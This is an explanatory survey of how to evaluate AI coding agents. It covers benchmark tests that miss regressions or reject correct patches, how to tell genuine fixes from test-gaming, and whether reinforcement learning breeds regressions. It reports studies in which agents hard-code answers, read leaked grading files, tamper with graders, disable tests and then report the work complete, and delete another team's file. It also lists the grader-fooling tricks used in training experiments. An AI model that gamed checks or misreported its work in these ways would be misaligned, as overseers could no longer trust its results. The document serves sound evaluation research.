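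In one of these cases, Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked only that example. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and displayed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. The withheld test also checked that a value with no valid JSON form was still displayed in Python's notation. The old code already did this, so the patch caused a regression that the generated test was too narrow to catch.

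Better tests for the issue reduce the risk that a patch breaks working code, but they don't remove it. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the benchmark's own tests for the fix, 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them (5.8%) still broke regression tests, as did 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%).

An agent can reduce this risk by also running the project's existing tests, if it picks the right ones. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often chose the wrong regression tests and often failed to reproduce the reported bug. Those agents ran on older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

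### Asking the maintainers

A project's maintainers know requirements that nobody wrote down. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 of the original human patches. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all 47 years before.

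METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would accept 34% of its patches. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under SWE-bench's tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

This does not mean that half of them were broken. For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

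- **Core functionality:** the patch does not fix the issue properly, or the fix has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something else in the repository.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, or ignores the project's conventions.

Complaints about code quality don't measure whether the program works, and they account for some of the differences between models. Claude Opus 4, for example, had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more whose only problem was code quality. An earlier METR study (2025) of 18 tasks also found that working code often needed changes to its tests, formatting or general quality before anyone could use it.

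The "breaks other code" category comes closest to counting regressions, but the count is not complete. A maintainer may file a regression under core functionality if the fix itself causes it. The maintainers also could not run the project's automated checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed tests. They had to find any damage by reading the code, which is hard when the damage is in a distant file.

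Such judgments also vary from person to person. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%). The models METR tested, the newest of which is Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again.

### Tests that reject correct patches

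Tests also often fail correct code, which makes agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. The test file for one task from the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the issue described. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

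OpenAI picked these tasks because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, so the rate across all 500 is at least 16%.

OpenAI bases its estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken on a later audit, which started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks found 249 broken (34.1%). In one broken task, The Decoder reports, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two.

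But the "broken" tasks include some whose tests check too little, as well as some whose tests reject correct code. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the 27.4% counted as broken.

An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. The difference from OpenAI's audit may come partly from how each chose its tasks. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which help identify tests that are too strict, whereas a lenient test tends to let attempts pass. The independent audit also found a test that requires a bug. In flipt, a software project, the operator "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of",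 and the benchmark had copied a test from before the developers fixed this, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding tests that must all pass can lower the number accepted but never raise it. A lower pass rate is therefore no evidence that the new tests are better. Someone still has to check how many of the newly rejected patches are actually wrong.

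## Telling a genuine fix from test-gaming

A wrong patch can pass the visible tests because the agent made an ordinary mistake that the tests don't catch, or because it exploited how they check its work. Better tests help with mistakes, but exploitation may also call for changes to the agent's training, instructions or access to the tests, so an evaluator needs to know which happened.

### Four outcomes

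In the invented shop from the first section, `parse_price("1,200")` crashes. The visible tests check that `"1,200"` gives `1200.0` and that `" 35 "` gives `35.0`. All four patches below pass both tests.

A genuine fix meets the requirement for every permitted input:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(clean(text).replace(",", ""))
```

An honest but incomplete fix uses a general method with a mistake in it. This one removes only the first comma:

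```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(clean(text).replace(",", "", 1))
```

Test overfitting without evident exploitation is harder to interpret. The patch fits the visible examples too closely, but neither the code nor the record of the agent's work shows that the agent was aiming at the tests:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    text = clean(text)
    if len(text) == 5 and text[1] == ",":
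        text = text[0] + text[2:]
    return float(text)
```

The code would look the same whether the agent generalised badly from the one price in the issue or wrote just enough to pass the test.

Test-gaming means passing tests by exploiting how they check the work instead of doing the task. The simplest kind is a stored answer:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text == "1,200":
        return 1200.0
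    return float(clean(text))
```

Other prices tell the four patches apart:

| Input | Genuine | Incomplete | Overfitted | Gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"1,200"` | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| `"3,400"` | Right | Right | Right | Crashes |
| `"12,500"` | Right | Right | Crashes | Crashes |
| `"1,200,000"` | Right | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes |

Three of the patches fail a held-out test that uses `"1,200,000"`, but the failures don't show which one is gamed. All three overfit the tests in the broad sense, since they pass the visible tests without meeting the general requirement.

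Whether a patch games the tests is a separate question from whether it causes a regression. The gamed patch changes the result only for a single string that used to crash, so it breaks nothing. The patch from the first section that strips commas inside `clean` fixes `parse_price` for all the prices in the table, but it also merges the customer's tags. An evaluator who looked only for gaming would flag the first patch and approve the second, even though only the second broke working code.

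### Overfitting before language models

Program repair tools produced overfitted patches long before language models could write code. Tools such as GenProg generated many variants of a faulty program and kept one that passed the tests. Wu and colleagues describe two studies from 2015 that examined such repairs more closely.

Zichao Qi and colleagues (not the group that proposed change contracts) reran archived patches. Some failed the tests they had supposedly passed, and others passed but damaged the program's functionality. This was partly because of how the tools ran the tests. Some setups checked only a weak proxy for the correct output. When the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, the setup used the patched interpreter to help check its own test results.

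Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to produce repairs for small programs and an independently written set to evaluate them. Repairs made with stronger tests did better on the independent set. Patches by novice human programmers also overfitted, and reducing patches to their smallest working form did not solve the problem.

None of this required an intention to cheat. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, Long and Rinard found that in the space two repair tools searched, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A tool that stops at the first passing patch is therefore likely to stop at a wrong one.

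### Judging the patch, the actions or the intent

Definitions of gaming differ in what they look at.

| Basis | Question | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Does the code pass the tests without doing the task? | Misses an agent that copied a correct solution from a leaked file |
| Actions | Did the agent use means that the task did not allow? | Misses stored answers if the agent was free to read the tests, and can count accidental access |
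| Intent | Was the agent trying to get credit without doing the work? | Misses an agent that regards its shortcut as legitimate |

A definition based on the patch works best when the true goal is easy to check. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file where it writes its answer and the file that holds the checker. The study counts a result as reward hacking if the checker accepts it but the arithmetic is wrong for the original problem. This is exact, because a wrong answer can only pass if the model has altered the problem or the checker. Few real software projects have such a precise check.

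*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead defines cheating by a model's actions, as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Under this definition, an agent that finds the reference solution and copies it has cheated, even though its patch will pass every held-out test.

Intent can mean the designer's or the agent's. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) defines reward hacking as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent, which an agent can do without realising it. The agent's intent is harder to establish. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit written rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, and takes this as a sign that models often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

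*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) includes transcripts that are hard to judge. In one, Claude Opus 5 found a leaked grading file and matched its solution to it, then told the user what it had done and offered to redo the task without the file. The model didn't deceive the user, but the result is weak evidence of whether it could have solved the task without the file. In another, GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the contents of a certain folder and considered whether it was still allowed to run the files there.

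It seems best to use an agent's patch and actions to decide whether it gamed the tests, and to record its stated reasons separately. An evaluator can check the code and commands, but the stated reasons may be incomplete or rationalisations.

### Why a failed held-out test does not prove gaming

It is tempting to argue that a patch passed the visible tests and failed the held-out ones, so the agent must have gamed them. Written out, the argument is:

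1. The patch really passed the visible tests and really failed a held-out test.
2. The held-out test checks something that the specification requires.
3. An agent that honestly attempted the task would have passed the held-out test.
4. Therefore the agent did not honestly attempt the task, and it gamed the visible tests.

Flaky tests and misread logs can make premise 1 false, and tests that demand unstated details can make premise 2 false, as the previous section described. But the argument usually fails at premise 3, because honesty doesn't guarantee competence. Smith and colleagues' novices fell short even though they presumably did their best.

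Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) rely on something close to premise 3 in *SpecBench* when they reason that a genuine agent could pass all their held-out tests. This kind of reasoning can mislabel genuine improvements, as in an earlier paper of theirs, reprinted in the appendix. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was each program's speed on its own, and the held-out score was the speed of training a whole model that used the program. They labeled an attempt as reward hacking if the program became faster alone but training did not, which happened 73.8% of the time. But a program can be genuinely faster and still take up so little of the training time that the gain disappears in measurement noise, and the label doesn't separate such cases from real exploits.

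Khalifa and colleagues argue that a solution that passes visible tests but fails held-out ones is not necessarily reward hacking, because ordinary errors produce the same pattern. They give two examples of such errors from models they trained. One solution sorted a list and limited each step correctly but did not make the first value 1, as required. Another added up time intervals but mishandled overlaps. Both passed because the visible tests happened not to exercise the mistake. The researchers do classify as reward hacking a function that returned a constant matching both visible tests, with a comment explaining that this was to make the test pass.

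To apply this distinction at scale, they had a small language model, GPT-5 nano, compare each solution with the visible and held-out tests. It flags solutions that copy specific values from the visible tests or return fixed values that satisfy those tests but would not generalise. The reported rate is the number of flagged solutions divided by the number that passed the visible tests. Dividing by all solutions would give a model that fails every visible test a rate of zero, the same as a model that never games the tests.

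The model's agreement with human raters was moderate to substantial, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.60 to 0.81. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In one set, the model and the raters gave the same label 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.60. This happens when nearly all cases fall into one category, so an evaluator of a rare behaviour should not rely on the raw percentage.

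Strictly speaking, a held-out failure is evidence of gaming, but it is often weak evidence. Suppose that 5% of the patches that pass the visible tests are gamed, and that 95% of gamed patches and 15% of honest ones fail the held-out tests. Out of 2,000 patches, 100 are gamed and 95 of those fail. The other 1,900 are honest, and 285 of those fail. So 95 of the 380 failures come from gaming:

$$P(\text{gamed} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.15} = 25\%.$$

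The failure raises the probability of gaming from 5% to 25%, but three out of four failed patches are still honest. If only 5% of honest patches failed, the probability of gaming after a failure would be 50%. The honest failure rate depends on how hard the task is and how thorough the visible tests are, so evaluators have to estimate it for each benchmark.

The share of gamed patches can also vary for the same model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If these were the shares of gamed patches in the calculation above, the probability that a held-out failure was due to gaming would be 83% in the first case and 11% in the second.

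### Comparing visible and held-out scores

A difference between visible and held-out scores may still be useful as an average over many attempts. In SpecBench, agents build 30 programs from a specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. If $s_v$ and $s_h$ are the shares of visible and held-out tests that a program passes, the gap is

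$$\Delta = s_v - s_h.$$

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models, in about 2,000 runs. Visible scores were close to the maximum in most settings. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower than its visible scores, depending on the search method used to choose which draft to develop. Large gaps were more common on large programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although the relationship was loose ($R^2 = 0.21$).

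Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. In the clearest case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler and submitted a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent selected the table because it had the higher visible score, so the selection rule was as responsible for the final result as the agent was.

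A much more common failure was a program whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues agree that this is not deliberate reward hacking.

SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier under human supervision. The compiler's developers had never used SpecBench, so it could not have been built to game SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of those tests but only 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The tests used in its development had checked only valid programs. So a gap this large can arise without gaming, because the held-out tests cover something different.

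The gap can also be small for bad reasons. It is zero for a program that fails every test and would be zero for a correct solution copied from a leaked file.

Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task and rose by 25 points on the C compiler. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points in a single run, so the fall may reflect only a few tests. SpecBench measures test overfitting in the broad sense quite well, but someone has to read the programs to learn how much of it is gaming.

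### Tests that contradict the specification

Another approach is to use tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters coding tasks so that the tests contradict the specification. In the shop example, `parse_price("1,200")` might have to return `1200.0` according to the issue, while the test passes only if it returns `1201.0`. An agent that follows the specification fails, so any pass counts as cheating, and no one has to judge the code.

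Khalifa and colleagues found that frontier models cheated often, at rates of up to 76% on the realistic variants. In August 2026, Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark and found cheating rates between 78% and 100%. The same four models cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, where agents solve programming problems and can easily store answers or edit the test files.

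This contrast probably arises because an agent on an impossible task must either cheat or fail, while on an ordinary task it can often pass honestly. High cheating rates on ImpossibleBench therefore show how agents behave when the tests conflict with the task, which also happens by accident in benchmarks with faulty tests. They don't show that most passing patches on ordinary tasks are gamed.

The method also assumes that the specification takes priority over the tests. A developer who finds that a test contradicts a ticket might reasonably conclude that the ticket is out of date, so a pass is convincing evidence of cheating only if the instructions make clear whether to follow the specification or the tests. The benchmark also distinguishes poorly between models when they all score between 78% and 100%.

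ImpossibleBench and SpecBench also differ on how results change with capability. ImpossibleBench found that stronger models generally cheated more, whereas SpecBench found that they had smaller gaps. Both results make sense if SpecBench's gap mostly reflects skill at building working software, and ImpossibleBench's cheating rate reflects how readily a model will satisfy a test even when that means failing the task.

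### Planting a shortcut

Evaluators can also place a shortcut in the environment and automatically record whether an agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text games such as Wordle. It gave models access to simulated files containing, for example, a leaked answer, a flaw in the game's code or an opponent's instructions. It tested 12 models on 21 games, with several games in a row so that a model could remember what it had found.

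The models took a shortcut in 17.2% of these sequences, averaged over four types of shortcut. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. It also varied greatly with the type of shortcut. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the leaked answer but exploited the flaw in the code 28% of the time. In a separate experiment with five models, most took shortcuts more often as the games became harder.

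Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench applies the idea to 89 coding and command-line tasks. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder that the agent could reach, and software logged every attempt to read or change them. They repeated the tasks with different instructions, three of which appear here:

| Model | No warning | General warning about shortcuts | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
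|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate went up. The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but cannot list shortcuts that no one has discovered yet.

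The study calls its rates a lower bound on reward hacking, since agents may have cheated in ways the researchers did not plant. The rates are a lower bound only if every logged access counts as cheating, which is doubtful when the agent had no warning. The folder contained a note meant to discourage exploration, but the text printed in the appendix only describes the files and does not forbid opening them. In one run, Gemini wrote that it had read a test file by accident. The rates from runs with a general warning are better evidence of gaming, although even there the log records only that an agent opened a file, not whether it used the contents.

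This design catches copied solutions that a comparison of visible and held-out scores would miss. But it doesn't examine the patch, so it cannot detect an agent that leaves the folder alone and hard-codes the answers to visible tests. The results also don't generalize well to other designs. Among the four models evaluated both ways, GLM-5.2 had the highest rate here and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

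### Reading transcripts of real sessions

Planted shortcuts and impossible tasks show what agents do in artificial situations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examines what they do in ordinary use, based on about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

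A language model used a written rubric to check each transcript for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means presenting the work as more complete or better verified than it was. Monitor evasion means weakening tests, review or other checks without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

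| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it could not convert and reported the conversion as complete. In other sessions, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them anyway.

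These rates measure how often agents oversell their work, which is different from how often they game tests. An agent can game a test by storing its answer and openly say so, or it can write a correct patch and exaggerate how thoroughly it checked it. Zhang also designed the rules particularly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the model may have missed some real ones. The large difference between the two collections suggests that the rate depends on who uses the agents and for what. Different models handled different kinds of session, so the data cannot be used to rank them.

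Transcripts of benchmark runs can be reviewed in the same way. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its transcript-reading tool reported. This check removes false accusations from the count, but it can't find cases the tool missed, and NIST warns that there may be some.

### Current rates

The most recent comparison of many models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these recent releases:

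| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

Cheating rates vary even more among other models on the tracker. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, gives Gray Swan's figures at the time of the launch as 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

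Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than test-gaming. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. This damaged the other team's work but was not an attempt to fool a test. The tracker's rates therefore should not be used directly as the share of gamed patches in a calculation like the one above.

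### Reaching a verdict on a patch

Reading the evidence seems to detect gaming better than adding tests does. Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, a language model judge and automatic detection of edits to test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, while held-out tests improved detection very little. Held-out tests are still needed to find out whether the patch works and what it breaks.

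An evaluator can combine these kinds of evidence as follows, for each patch recorded as passing the visible tests:

1. Restore the original test files and run the visible tests again in a fresh environment. If the patch now fails, find out whether the agent altered the tests or the checker, or whether the test is unreliable.
2. Read the transcript. If the agent passed by using something the task had put off limits or by changing the checks without permission, the verdict is test-gaming, even if the patch is correct.
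3. Read the patch for code that makes sense only as a response to the tests, such as stored answers. It helps to replace the values in the visible tests with others that the specification treats in the same way, as with `"3,400"` for `"1,200"`. If the patch passed because of stored answers, the verdict is test-gaming.
4. Run the held-out tests several times, and check that the specification supports each one that fails. If no valid failure remains and a reviewer finds that the patch meets the requirement, the verdict is a genuine fix.
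5. If a valid failure remains, look for its cause. A mistake in an otherwise general method makes the patch an honest but incomplete fix. If the code instead follows the visible examples too closely, and the transcript gives no sign of exploitation, the verdict is test overfitting without evident exploitation.
6. If the transcript is missing, the specification is silent on the point or reviewers disagree, the verdict is "uncertain".

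A patch is not suspect just because it differs from the developers' own. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 had different code from the developers' version and some changed a different part of the program.

They also recommend keeping uncertain judgments in the published results, because forcing every patch into one of the four outcomes would hide how much the gaming rate depends on guesses. Suppose an evaluator examines 200 patches, finds 6 gamed and cannot decide about 14. The gaming rate is then between 3% and 10%, depending on how many of the undecided patches were gamed. The evaluator should also check every patch for regressions, whether or not it was gamed, and report that result separately.

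## Does reinforcement learning make regressions more likely?

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that counted regressions in the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Controlled experiments show that such training can teach models to game tests, which is different from breaking code that already worked. The case that it increases regressions rests mainly on reasoning about how rewards work.

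### The argument

1. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward.
2. The reward depends on a limited set of tests.
3. Some regressions fail none of those tests, so they do not lower the reward.
4. Therefore training leaves these regressions in place or makes them more common.

The first three steps are sound if "raises the reward" means raising it relative to other attempts at the same issue. On step 3, the PatchDiff results suggested that roughly 7% of accepted patches contained a regression.

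Step 4 combines a safe conclusion with a much stronger one. If a regression does not change the reward, the reward neither discourages nor encourages it directly. A hidden regression becomes more common only if the behaviour that causes it also helps the agent earn reward.

In the shop example, an agent can fix `parse_price` safely, or it can edit the shared helper `clean` and merge the customer's tags by accident. Suppose that a share $p$ of attempts edit the helper, that these attempts pass the visible tests with probability $a$, and that the other attempts pass with probability $b$. An attempt's advantage is its own reward minus the average reward of the others, so the expected advantage of editing the helper is

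$$a - \big[\,p\,a + (1-p)\,b\,\big] = (1-p)(a-b).$$

If both kinds of attempt pass equally often, the expected advantage of helper edits is zero. Their share may still drift by chance, but the reward does not favor either kind. If 20% of attempts edit the helper and the others pass half the time, a 70% pass rate for helper edits gives them an expected advantage of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so they become more common. If they pass only 30% of the time, their expected advantage is $-0.16$ and they become rarer, even though no test checks the tags.

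A habit such as editing shared helpers also shows up in many tasks, and in some of them tests cover the helper's other callers. Breaking one of those callers reduces the reward to 0. An agent that learns from such tasks to check the other callers may keep doing so where no test would catch the mistake. Pass-to-pass tests could therefore reduce regressions that they don't detect.

But training can also reward harmful behaviour. Bypassing a check is often the quickest way to remove a false error, as in the SymPy patch that let imaginary coordinates through. A broad edit may fix the reported case without the agent locating the bug exactly. If such shortcuts make an attempt more likely to pass, training strengthens them along with the damage they do. It is hard to predict which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between training sets.

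Whether regressions become more likely also depends on whether they are counted per attempt or per passing patch. Suppose 7% of passing patches contain a hidden regression both before and after training, while the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the number of passing patches with a hidden regression rises from 28 to 42. A team that merges every passing patch will see more regressions, although each merged patch is no more likely to contain one than before.

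### The comparison that would settle it

An experimenter would need at least three versions of one model: the model before reinforcement learning, one trained with only fail-to-pass tests in the reward, and one trained with pass-to-pass tests as well. All three should get the same tools, tasks and time limits, and the two trained versions should get the same amount of training. The experimenter would then count regressions with tests held out from training.

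| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Before training vs. fail-to-pass only | The effect of rewarding the requested change alone |
| Fail-to-pass only vs. both kinds of test | The effect of adding pass-to-pass tests to the reward |
| Before training vs. both kinds of test | The overall effect of the usual recipe |

A trained model usually solves harder tasks than earlier versions did, and it may also be easier to break something in those tasks. An experimenter who looks only at passing patches is therefore comparing the versions on different tasks. Reporting the regression rate on tasks that every version solves, alongside the overall rate, would remove most of this problem.

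Comparing two commercial models cannot replace this experiment, because the models may also differ in size, pretraining data, the example solutions they imitated and the software that runs them as agents. Their developers rarely publish the reward used in training. Even the direction of a trend can depend on the measure, as ImpossibleBench and SpecBench showed.

The closest thing to the right experiment comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, whose own task collection supplied the training data. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks followed by 700 command-line tasks. If $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are the results of the $n$ checks on the requested behaviour, the reward is

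$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j & \text{if every pass-to-pass test passes,} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An attempt that passes all 100 pass-to-pass tests but satisfies only 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 checks but fails a single pass-to-pass test scores 0. The agent can therefore never raise its score by breaking old behaviour to add new behaviour.

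This partial-credit reward also penalises regressions on more tasks than the all-or-nothing reward does. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, 8 attempts have a 43% chance of all failing or all passing. In that case, the all-or-nothing reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so a patch that broke working code is penalised no more than one that only failed to complete the task. The partial-credit reward still ranks the patch that broke working code below any patch that kept the old behaviour and made some progress.

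After training, the model scored higher on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. On one of them, also called DeepSWE but unrelated to Together AI's agent, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Before training, the model failed 83 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks in their own run, and 13 of those failed attempts (16%) broke at least one pass-to-pass test. The paper doesn't report the same figure for the trained model, so these results don't show whether training made regressions more likely.

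It gives an example in which the task was to stop web page content from jumping around while loading, without losing any visible elements. The original model did this partly by deleting two components, and judged in its final review that the deletion was harmless. The trained model first listed what had to stay, then kept the components and changed how it applied their visual effects.

One would hope for this result from a reward that penalises regressions. However, Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. A model that passes has broken nothing that the grader checks, so these tasks could hardly show the trained model causing a detectable regression. The training task specifications also state what must not change, which ordinary bug reports seldom do. The model may have learned to follow these stated constraints rather than to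 look for dependencies that nobody mentioned.

No version of the model was trained without the pass-to-pass rule. The order of the tasks offers a partial substitute, because the command-line tasks came last and had no pass-to-pass tests. Counting regressions after the repository tasks and again at the end would show whether they became more common once the penalty was gone. This would be suggestive at best, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too. The published results cover only the final version, so they don't allow this comparison.

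### Training experiments on gaming

Researchers have run experiments that track gaming in the same models throughout training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how cheating spreads between agents, but the researchers began by training single agents to cheat. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models. They trained each model for 500 steps on 1,461 hard problems from programming contests and set aside another 163 problems.

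The reward came from a lenient grader, which ran the tests in the same folder as the model's files. A model could fool it in three ways:

- stop the test program early with a signal that means success
- return an object that claims to be equal to everything
- add a settings file that makes failed tests show up as passed

A strict grader, which had no influence on the training, called the model's function directly in a separate process and compared the output as text. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the lenient grader and failed the strict one.

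When the prompt described the tricks, the lenient pass rate rose for all four models, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed the rise and made it somewhat smaller, but did not prevent it. Warning them that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such tricks did not prevent it either.

In the other version, the prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention cheating. The models had instead been trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the tricks and called them misaligned, followed by ordinary instruction training. The lenient pass rate again rose above the strict one for all four models, and the three tricks explained most of the difference. When the Qwen models passed the strict grader, they did so mainly by storing the answers to the tests. The strict grader couldn't catch this because it used the same test inputs.

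This is good evidence for step 1 of the argument, because training strengthened behaviour that earned reward even when the models had learned that the behaviour was wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how often gaming arises in normal training. The researchers told the models about the tricks, and the problems were so hard for these models that honest work earned almost nothing. In the formula above, $b$ was close to zero, so any trick that worked had a large advantage.

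Khalifa and colleagues used an easier task, the arithmetic game in which a model can edit both its answer and the checker. They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game itself.

Before reinforcement learning, they then trained the models that had not learned to cheat to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. The cheating rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began, but it peaked at 80% to 90% during training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B received the same examples, and its rate stayed near zero throughout.

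The most informative comparison removed the cheating solutions before the imitation stage and then repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the problems correctly. The same flawed reward therefore produced almost total cheating or almost none, depending on a tiny fraction of the earlier training data. Even when the reward has a loophole, training can strengthen the shortcut only if the model sometimes tries it.

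The habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that were not part of the training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, Khalifa and colleagues measured how many gamed them:

| Model | Before the added training | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

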